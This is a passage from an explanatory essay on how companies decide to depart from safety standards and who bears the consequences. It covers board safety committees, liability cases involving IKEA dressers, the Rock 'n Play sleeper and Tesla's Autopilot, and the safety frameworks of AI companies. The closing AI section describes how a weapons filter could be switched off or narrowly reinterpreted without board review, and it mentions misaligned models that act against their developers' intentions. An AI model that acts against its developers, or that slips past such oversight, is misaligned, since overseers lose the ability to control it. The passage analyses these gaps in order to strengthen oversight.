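| Who accepts the residual risk | Anna Reyes, vice president for refining | Mining's accountable executive |
| Who decides | The board safety committee, because people outside could die and the safety head objects | NASA's rule that dissent goes upward |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027. If nobody has tested the valves by then, the unit shuts down. | Comply or explain, in part |
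| Open departures at this refinery | 23, of which nine concern relief valves. Managers have already extended four of the nine. | Mining's Deviance Accountability Report |

The delay would save $4 million, which is more than its expected cost to everyone, estimated at between $300,000 and $3 million. At the high end of that range, it would probably still fail the British test of gross disproportion. The directors can instead spend $500,000 to have the six most important valves tested in March, which would satisfy the safety head, and let the other thirty wait.

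Directors would also see that nine of the refinery's 23 open departures concern relief valves. This suggests that the refinery schedules too few shutdowns to test its valves on time, which is a more suitable problem for a board to discuss than any single valve.

Directors should decide only a few departures themselves. A plant manager could decide on departures that might at worst injure one worker, and a vice president could decide on those that might at worst kill one. The board committee would decide on departures that could kill several people or anyone outside the plant, and on any that safety staff formally object to. It would receive a quarterly count of the rest, sorted by type and age.

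The person who accepts the residual risk should not be the one who asked for the departure. Signing alone does not make Reyes personally liable, but she will probably read the page more carefully if an investigator might one day ask her about it. Her successor will also know from the signature whose reasoning to check.

### Do board safety structures reduce accidents?

Nobody has good direct evidence on whether board safety committees prevent major accidents, largely because such accidents are rare. Suppose 200 companies each have a 1 percent chance of a major accident every year, and half of them set up safety committees that cut their risk in half. The expected totals after ten years are about ten accidents at the companies without committees and five at the others. Even if committees made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 percent of the time,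 so a real and very valuable effect could go unnoticed.

Deaths are common enough in hospitals to compare death rates under different board arrangements. In a 2008 study based on a survey of American hospital leaders, Joanna Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent said their boards had a committee for quality of care. Hospitals with such committees had lower death rates for six common conditions. The committees may not be the reason, because the study compared hospitals at only one point in time and well-run hospitals may be more likely to set up committees.

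The evidence on expert directors is more mixed, and some of the best of it comes from banks. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found in 2014 that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. These directors may have understood the risks and judged that they would pay off for shareholders. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that banks with stronger and more independent risk management were less exposed to extreme losses. Their measure of risk management included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Bank losses are very different from explosions, but the two studies suggest that a board gains more from a powerful safety officer than from a director who knows the industry.

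Linking pay to safety has worked poorly where companies measured the wrong thing. Eleven people died when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010. The following year, Transocean, which owned the rig, told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety based on its overall incident figures, and it paid its executives safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

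Bonuses and committees can also be merely symbolic. In a 2009 study of 469 American companies in polluting industries, Pascual Berrone and Luis Gomez-Mejia reported that good environmental performance raised chief executives' pay. But companies with an explicit environmental pay policy and a board environmental committee rewarded it no more than the others did. The study measured pay rather than accidents, so it shows only that these policies and committees may not change what a company rewards. The tailings standard requires companies to base either the incentive pay or the performance reviews of people responsible for dams partly on public safety, but it does not prescribe a measure.

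The evidence for disclosure is stronger. In 2010 Congress required mine owners that file reports with the American securities regulator to include their safety records, which were already public on another government website. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file, before and after the change. In a 2017 paper they estimated that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. The comparison group makes this study much more convincing than the hospital survey, although most of the injuries were ordinary ones, not the result of disasters. If putting already public figures in reports that investors read can have this effect, publishing a count of open safety departures might be worth trying.

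### When the form becomes a ritual

Many engineers will object that a departure record is one more form, and that people learn to fill in forms without thinking. The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, supports this objection. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its contractor, BAE Systems, had recently worked through the aircraft's hazards for a "safety case", a document meant to show that the plane was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. People involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after thirty years of flying.

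Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when eight hospitals around the world tried a surgical safety checklist. Ontario, Canada, then told all its hospitals to use checklists. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported that the death rate at 101 of those hospitals went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The Ontario hospitals may have had less room to improve, or the first study may have overstated the benefit. But staff probably use a checklist differently when they volunteer to try it than when they have to report using it.

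Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short and easy to understand, and that the people who operate the equipment, rather than contractors, write them. A one-page limit on departure records would help make them easy to understand too. NASA has a separate route for requirements that plainly do not apply, such as rules for human spaceflight on a robotic mission, so trivial cases do not distract from serious ones.

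Directors can check for themselves whether approval has become a ritual. If they approved all sixty requests they received last year, either managers are screening requests very well or nobody is really deciding. If the safety head's comments are the same in every record, he is probably not writing them carefully. The company can also send someone to compare a few records with conditions at the plant. In the invented case, that person would only have to read a pressure gauge and check whether there was an office next to the cracking unit.

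None of these features has been properly tested, but the expiry date has the clearest rationale. Without one, a permission continues until somebody ends it, as happened with the shuttle waivers that went a decade without review. With one, anyone who wants to keep departing from the standard has to request an extension. Extensions can still become routine, so each should need approval from a higher level than the last, so that a plant manager who repeatedly delays a valve test soon has to explain why to the chief executive.

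## Who pays when a declined standard ends in harm?

If a valve sticks after a refinery puts off testing it, investigators can see from the departure record who accepted the risk. That person seldom pays for the accident. The company usually compensates the victims, its insurers may cover part of the cost, and its shareholders bear the rest. The standard the company declined can affect how much it owes, because a voluntary standard can gain legal force after an accident.

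### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Breaking a safety law often settles this point in American courts. Departing from a voluntary standard does not, but the victim's lawyers can usually show the standard to the jury as evidence of what careful companies do. They can also use it to argue that the company should have known of the danger and had a remedy available. A company that followed the standard can cite it in its defence.

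Following the standard is not a complete defence, though. In March 1928 two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable in 1932, in a case named after one of them, the *T.J. Hooper*. He reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* lists later rulings that quote the passage.

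A company may have to report a product to a regulator even if it was legal to sell the product without meeting a voluntary standard. American makers of consumer goods must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they have information suggesting that a product has a seriously hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of death. They must also report a failure to meet a voluntary standard if the commission has formally relied on that standard instead of writing its own rule. General Motors paid its $35 million penalty for breaking a similar reporting duty, not for fitting a weak ignition switch.

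A company may decline most standards, but it may not tell customers that it meets a standard when it doesn't. Regulators and buyers can sue over deceptive claims even if the product broke no safety law, though buyers may struggle to sue as a large group. Tesla customers, for example, have accused the company of exaggerating how well its cars drive themselves. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's reply that nobody has shown that all of these customers saw the web page in question.

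### IKEA's dressers

A small child who climbs an open drawer can pull a dresser over. The American furniture industry's voluntary standard required a dresser to stay upright, without being fixed to a wall, with a 50-pound weight hanging on an open drawer. IKEA's popular Malm dressers did not meet it. The Associated Press (2016) reported that Lars Petersson, the head of IKEA's American business, said the company sold its dressers with instructions to fix them to a wall. In effect, IKEA was relying on its customers to provide the stability that manufacturers had to build in under the standard.

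Many customers did not anchor their dressers to a wall. CPSC's *Following an Additional Child Fatality, IKEA Recalls 29 Million MALM* (2016) lists four children who died between 2011 and 2016 when unanchored Malm dressers tipped over. Other IKEA models had killed three more children since 1989.

After two of the Malm deaths, both in 2014, IKEA and the regulator offered owners free wall-fixing kits in July 2015. They did not tell owners that the dresser failed the industry's standard, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2016), an advocacy group. IKEA kept selling the dresser. In February 2016 a Malm killed a 22-month-old boy in Minnesota, and that June the company stopped sales and offered refunds.

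The recall shows how much force a voluntary standard can acquire. No law had required IKEA's dressers to meet the standard, but the recall covered those above certain heights that did not. CPSC's *RCA* (2016), a ballot paper for the regulator's commissioners, tied the alleged defect to the same test.

In December 2016 IKEA agreed to pay $50 million to the families of three of the children. In May 2017 a recalled Malm dresser killed two-year-old Jozef Dudek. IKEA announced the recall again that November, and CPSC's *IKEA Reannounces Recall of MALM and Other Models of Chests and Dressers* (2017) reduced the number of dressers involved to 17.3 million. IKEA later settled with Jozef's parents for $46 million. AHFA, a furniture trade group, reported that the ineffective recall was a key reason for the size of the payment.

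The two settlements come to about $5.55 for each of those dressers. If a stable design had cost more than that, a company that considered only payments to victims' families might have judged the standard not worth meeting. But recalls are expensive too. If one owner in twenty had claimed a $100 refund, IKEA would have paid about $87 million more, not counting lost sales.

In December 2022, Congress passed a law on dresser stability that ended companies' choice over whether to follow a standard. In April 2023, the regulator made a newer version of the industry's standard mandatory, effective that September (CPSC 2023). IKEA welcomed the decision. The regulator estimated that falling dressers and similar furniture had killed 199 children between January 2000 and April 2022 (National Law Review).

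One commissioner, Richard Trumka, voted against the rule. In his dissent, published by CPSC, he complained that the industry had written the rule for itself over the objections of the agency's scientists, and predicted that at least one child a year would die as a result. Commissioner Mary Boyle thought the standard met the requirements Congress had set and would make a meaningful difference.

No public record shows what IKEA's directors knew about the standard or the deaths. Foundations own the IKEA companies, so they have no outside shareholders who could bring a derivative suit and demand the board's minutes.

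### The Rock 'n Play

IKEA failed its industry's standard, whereas Fisher-Price, a toy company owned by Mattel, helped write one that its product could pass. Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play Sleeper, launched in October 2009, held a baby at a 30-degree angle, although the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs on a firm mattress.

Most public information about Fisher-Price's decisions comes from *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. The report is plainly hostile to the company, but it relies heavily on company documents and interviews with employees.

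Fisher-Price's internal safety committee asked three times between August 2008 and February 2009 for research on how babies would lie in the product. An October 2008 form marked the design "unacceptable" until the baby's proper position was assured. The company never commissioned research showing that babies could safely sleep at a 30-degree angle. It consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician.

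In 2010 the CPSC proposed to limit the angle of bassinets to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected in writing, and the CPSC excluded inclined sleepers from the rule and suggested that ASTM International, a standards body, cover them instead. A Fisher-Price engineer led the ASTM committee, whose 2015 standard allowed angles of up to 30 degrees, the same angle as Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play. ASTM has no written reason for the figure. According to CPSC staff, early discussions started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and lowered it for safety, although paediatricians were already warning parents not to leave babies asleep in car seats.

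Roy Benaroch, a paediatrician, wrote to Fisher-Price in February 2013 that its inclined sleeper was unsafe for routine sleep. The company replied nearly three weeks later that the sleeper "complies with all applicable standards". That may have been literally true, but no American standard then limited the sleeper's angle, and the standard for inclined sleepers was still two years away. A parent could easily have taken the reply to mean that somebody independent had checked the sleeper.

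Canada's health agency would not let Fisher-Price sell the product as a sleeper. The company asked 327 expectant mothers about alternative names and found them much less interested in buying a "Soother". It stopped selling the product in Canada and kept the original name in the United States.

In February 2018, Fisher-Price reported 14 deaths involving the Rock 'n Play to the regulator under its duty to report defects, but denied that the product was defective or had caused any of the deaths. Its consultants later calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a cot. The regulator rejected the comparison, partly because the consultants had counted cot sales and missed the many cots that families hand down or buy second-hand.

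The public heard none of this, because federal law severely restricts what the CPSC may disclose about a named product without the manufacturer's agreement. In early 2019 CPSC staff accidentally sent unredacted figures to the magazine Consumer Reports, which linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play. Fisher-Price offered to stop sales and send owners a new warning label. The CPSC insisted on refunds, and the company recalled 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April 2019.

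More than fifty babies died in the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper that brought in at least $200 million. Many families sued and settled privately. In 2024 Fisher-Price and Mattel agreed to pay $19 million to settle a class action by people who had bought the sleeper. The CPSC's study of inclined sleepers cost $248,000 and found none of the tested products safe for sleep. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022), the CPSC banned inclined sleepers in June 2021, days before a hearing on the committee's findings, and Congress passed its own ban the following year.

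The staff report says Mattel controlled all the key decisions, but not whether Mattel's directors ever heard about the deaths. The most senior safety official it quotes is a Fisher-Price vice president. In *Chairwoman Maloney Opening Statement*, Maloney said only that employees had admitted the company knew.

Another manufacturer, Dorel, told the committee that it had consulted no doctor about its own inclined sleepers because it relied on ASTM's expertise. A weak standard can spread a mistake through an industry, because each company can cite the standard instead of checking its own product. Under Hand's reasoning in *T.J. Hooper*, a jury can reject that defence.

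### Tesla's Autopilot

In 2017, along with its request for better driver monitoring, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent their driver-assistance systems from working in conditions the systems were not designed for. Tesla's manual told owners to use automatic steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. Four years later, Tesla still had not responded to the recommendations, and the NTSB's chairwoman objected that the company was offering drivers newer software before fixing the shortcomings investigators had found, Insurance Journal reported.

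On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in the Florida Keys. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 miles per hour, above the system's limit of 45 for that road, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

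According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He had often restored it by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. The order also records his admission that watching the road was his job.

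Tesla's defence relied on a voluntary standard. Guidance from SAE International, the engineers' standards body, let drivers of such cars decide when to use each feature, so Tesla argued that its design matched industry practice in 2019. The victims' lawyers replied that General Motors was already restricting its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

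She also excluded the NTSB's accident reports, even their factual sections. Federal law keeps them out of damages suits, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), though jurors could learn of 211 accident reports from another agency, NHTSA, as evidence that Tesla had been warned. Excluding the NTSB's reports helps keep accident investigations separate from arguments about blame. But it also means a company that ignores an NTSB recommendation may have less to fear in court than one that ignores an industry standard, because victims can't use the report explaining the recommendation as evidence.

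In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reported. The case concerned Autopilot's warnings as well as its design, so the verdict does not mean the jury found that Tesla should have followed the NTSB's advice.

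Bloom upheld the $243 million award in February 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed, and Curley (2026) reported on 9 November that the company was still urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness. Tesla (2025) had also argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If the appeals court accepts only that argument, the company will still owe about $170 million.

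No public record shows whether Tesla's board discussed the NTSB's recommendations before the crash. The NTSB's chairwoman wrote about them in October 2021 to Elon Musk, who was both chief executive and a director, so at least one director knew of them by then.

### Prosecuting executives

IKEA, Mattel and Tesla paid or owe money as companies. American prosecutors can also charge individual executives, most easily under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In 1975 the Supreme Court used it to uphold the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that Park had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to, but not that he took part in it or intended it. An officer can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent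 or correct the violation.

The penalties can include prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an egg company that caused a large salmonella outbreak, to three months in prison each. The government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated.

The doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offences, and it requires a violation of the law. It would not apply to an oil executive who lawfully let a refinery test its valves every twenty-four months. It might apply to a food executive whose company declined a voluntary hygiene standard, because selling contaminated food is an offence whatever standards the company follows.

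Paul Kruse was in roughly that position. He was chief executive of Blue Bell when its ice cream caused the fatal listeria outbreak. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to shipping contaminated food and agreed to pay a total of $19.35 million. Prosecutors charged Kruse with felonies, alleging that he had schemed to hide the contamination from customers. In 2022 the jury could not agree on a verdict. The following year he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that did not require proof of intent, and paid a $100,000 fine.

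The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In 2021 the Department of Justice charged the company with conspiring to deceive the FAA about the 737 MAX's MCAS software, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and met the agreement's other terms. Most of the money went to airlines, $500 million went to the crash victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

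In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop its prosecution of Boeing in exchange for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he doubted that the deal served the public. Victims' families challenged the dismissal. The only person prosecuted over the 737 MAX crashes was Mark Forkner, a technical pilot well below the executives who had approved the plane, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

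Prosecutors had more success against Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, after an explosion in one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. He served a year in prison for conspiring to violate mine-safety standards. Those standards were law, and prosecutors had evidence that he had personally pressed managers to put production first. An executive who declines a voluntary standard, even to put production first, usually hasn't broken a comparable rule.

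### Who pays a settlement?

Directors almost never pay with their own money. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner reported in 2006 that they had found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had done so. Insurers normally pay, as they did when Boeing's directors settled the suit over the MAX crashes. The company buys the insurance, so its shareholders pay the premiums. After a derivative suit, the insurer pays the settlement to the company, the company pays the shareholders' lawyers, and the insurer can raise the next premium.

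Insurers could make boards more careful. However, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for a 2010 book and concluded that insurers adjust their prices for risk but do little to monitor the companies they cover. Even when insurers pay, directors still have to give evidence and explain themselves to colleagues, and they risk losing other board seats.

Insurance matters more when a company fails. Rosen (2022), in *A Lapse in Safety Can Lead to Lawsuits for Directors and Officers*, points out that claims against directors may be the only source of money for ordinary creditors in a bankruptcy. He adds that directors who resign remain liable for what happened before they left. If the company has little money or insurance, its victims may bear most of the loss.

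Punitive damages are harder to pass on. Florida generally does not let a company insure against them when the misconduct is its own, so Tesla's shareholders would probably bear most of the $200 million. They could afford it, since the whole award is less than Tesla's average daily revenue.

### Do such penalties deter?

A penalty deters only if the person deciding thinks it might happen to him. Suppose a plant manager puts off valve tests for six months, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion. If prosecutors would have a 1 in 20 chance of convicting him after an explosion, his added risk of conviction is 1 in 20,000. Even if a conviction would cost him $5 million, the expected cost is $250, far less than a $10,000 bonus for meeting his production target. If the company's auditors had a 1 in 5 chance of discovering the late tests and cancelling that bonus, the expected cost of losing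 it would be $2,000. People may fear prison far more than this arithmetic suggests, but the example shows why a modest, early penalty can deter more than a severe one that is very unlikely.

In a 2016 review of studies of corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little sign that punishment alone deterred it. Combinations of measures, such as inspections with both penalties and education, worked better. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections with similar ones it had not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The random selection makes this unusually good evidence, though it concerns ordinary injuries and binding rules.

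Publicity can also be a strong deterrent. In a 2020 paper, Johnson studied press releases in which the federal workplace-safety agency named companies with serious violations. After a release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73 percent fewer violations at their next inspections. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 inspections to get the same improvement.

Evidence on lawsuits is more mixed. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that accidents involving those planes then became less common, whereas they should have become more common if the threat of lawsuits had been keeping the planes safe. This was probably because owners and pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer took more care. The finding does not apply well to bystanders like Naibel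 Benavides Leon, who can't protect themselves by maintaining someone else's car. The planes were also already built, so the study provides little evidence about whether liability makes new designs safer.

Groups with an obvious interest in the positions they took have argued both sides of this question in Tesla's appeal. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

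Liability probably influences a company most clearly after its first large loss, when executives can see that ignoring a known danger is expensive. Even then, the company may not adopt the safeguard investigators wanted. After pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled its cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's controls, but it still did not restrict the system to the roads it was designed for.

### Does liability discourage standards and records?

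Declining to adopt published standards would do very little to protect a company from cases like these. IKEA had not built the Malm to the industry's test, but the regulator still used the test against it. A victim's lawyers can do the same with any well-known standard, even if the company never promised to follow it.

The worry is more serious for a company's own rules, especially when they are stricter than anyone else's. Suppose one refinery company requires valve tests every twelve months and its competitors require them every twenty-four. If each company has a valve fail eighteen months after its last test, only the stricter company has broken its own rule, and its lawyers may advise it to adopt the looser schedule.

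Virginia's highest court held in 1915 that a company cannot fix its legal duty to others by adopting private rules. Courts there have generally kept such rules from juries, while most other American courts admit them as evidence of what care required. Virginia's approach protects careless companies as well as careful ones. Under it, a jury might never learn that BP had its own rule for replacing dangerous stacks like the one at Texas City. It seems better to let jurors see the rule and tell them that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does.

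A company's records can also be used against it, as Ford's were in the Pinto case. Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages against Tesla because there was enough evidence that the company knew of Autopilot's dangers (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash*). Such rulings may encourage companies to keep few notes, as GM's staff did.

There is some evidence from hospitals that being open about errors need not be ruinous. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and that the cost of claims fell too. Many hospital lawyers had expected more lawsuits. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were declining in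 Michigan generally, so the programme may explain only part of the fall.

The law could also give companies less reason to avoid putting dangers in writing. American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence in a lawsuit, but seldom for keeping no record in the first place. Britain requires the operators of its most hazardous chemical sites to give the regulator a written report on how a major accident could happen and what they have done to prevent it. Since every such operator has to create evidence of what it knew, writing the danger down doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to competitors.

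## Who may approve a departure at an AI company?

Before any law required it, AI companies began describing in writing how their products could cause a disaster. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Because each company sets its own thresholds, chooses the tests and judges the results, its internal rules largely determine who can approve a departure and who hears about it.

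### What a safety framework requires

A typical framework requires safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level.

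Anthropic promises to keep at least the protections it calls ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. These protections include filters that block dangerous answers, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and security controls against theft of the model.

A refinery manager knows when he has skipped a valve test, but it is much harder to say when a model's help with a weapon becomes "significant". Anthropic's latest rules depend even more on judgement. For future capabilities, they mostly call for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, whereas earlier versions listed specific safeguards. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, and detailed rules go out of date quickly in a new industry. But the change makes it easier to read the rules narrowly, because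 someone at the company has to decide whether an argument is strong.

### How a departure travels at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who puts the policy into practice. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report on its models and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then approve the report and decide whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

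The directors therefore usually hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. But they also receive the objections, which BP's directors did not get from Texas City.

Suppose a team at Anthropic wants to turn off a weapons filter for some contractors for a month because it keeps blocking harmless work. If the last risk report described the filter, the company must either keep it on or record the deviation. It must also disclose the deviation if it is noteworthy, generally in a later report. The policy does not name anyone who must approve the deviation beforehand.

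The team might argue instead that the rule was never meant for contractors. The Responsible Scaling Officer would decide that question, because the job includes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the team wanted to change the rule, the chief executive and the officer would have to propose new wording, and the board would have to approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic would then publish the new text and list the changes. The board may therefore never hear of a narrow interpretation that has the same effect as a change it would have had to approve.

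Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would be a better check on the chief executive if the board controlled the officer's appointment and pay, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require this. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder has the standing to stop a release but also has a large stake in the company's success.

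Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes were minor, but the last two versions revised the thresholds for new biological weapons and for AI that automates research. The research threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. It said it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

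The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to modify a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending. Directors who have to approve a new threshold could apply that higher bar by asking which existing models come close to the old one.

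### Reports of noncompliance

Anthropic's employees can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, they must be able to choose a director. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. Its updated procedure, published in March 2026, also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic 2026).

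The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It must hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. General Motors had no comparable rule when its engineers and lawyers were dealing with the ignition switch.

This system works best for clear breaches. If the officer has already ruled that the policy does not apply to contractors, an employee who objects is disputing an interpretation, and an investigator may well find no breach. About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether the company has followed the policy, but it covers only the main procedures. It would check that the officer approved the risk report without judging whether the approval was wise.

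Other employees provide some protection, because at least 200 must receive each risk report without redactions. That is about 4 percent of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Before July, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to receive the full report. They now receive a version with minimal redactions.

### Should a rival's recklessness count?

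Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to approve a risk report, rather than just receive it, if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to proceed. Marginal risk is the danger that the company's models add to what rivals' models already create.

Williams and Freund describe version 3.0 as requiring this approval when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. It needs the board's approval only if marginal risk plays a major role in that justification. The policy does not define "major", so the Responsible Scaling Officer could end up deciding whether the officer's own decision needs the board's approval.

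Marginal risk is reasonable to consider, but if each company counts only its own, most of the total risk can go uncounted. Suppose one poorly protected model on the market creates a 1 percent yearly chance of a biological attack, and each further model adds only 0.1 percentage points because an attacker needs just one. If five companies release such models, the total chance is 1.4 percent. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would reduce that chance by only 0.1 points. Those five reductions add up to 0.5 points, leaving 0.9 points that no company counts.

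None of the five companies can fix this alone, which is Anthropic's main argument for the current policy. Anthropic says that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful. A company that benefits from the argument is poorly placed to judge whether they are, so there is a good case for requiring its directors to approve a departure.

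Rivals' conduct has become more important with each major version of Anthropic's policy. The first let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed it to lower safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The third dropped the implied promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

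Anthropic's rules also become stricter in two cases that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it must delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safety. But rivals keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. When the evidence is unclear, the stricter duties do not apply, so those who favor caution must prove their case, as opponents of the Challenger launch had to the night before it.

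Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. This would take little effort and would not depend on how executives describe their reasons. If releases are frequent, approval could become routine. The board could avoid this by voting only on the first model to cross each threshold and on any release to which safety staff formally object.

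### The Trust and the share offering

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public. To add that accountability, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

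Version 3.2 of the policy, issued in April 2026, entitled the trustees to regular briefings. It also let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. If the Trust does not demand a review, Anthropic has to commission a full one only if a report both covers a model that can largely automate AI research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

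Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it was using a more capable model internally and did not plan to release it. The company weighed absolute and marginal risk and concluded that continuing to develop AI was worth the danger. thezvi notes that the Trust had not asked for an outside review.

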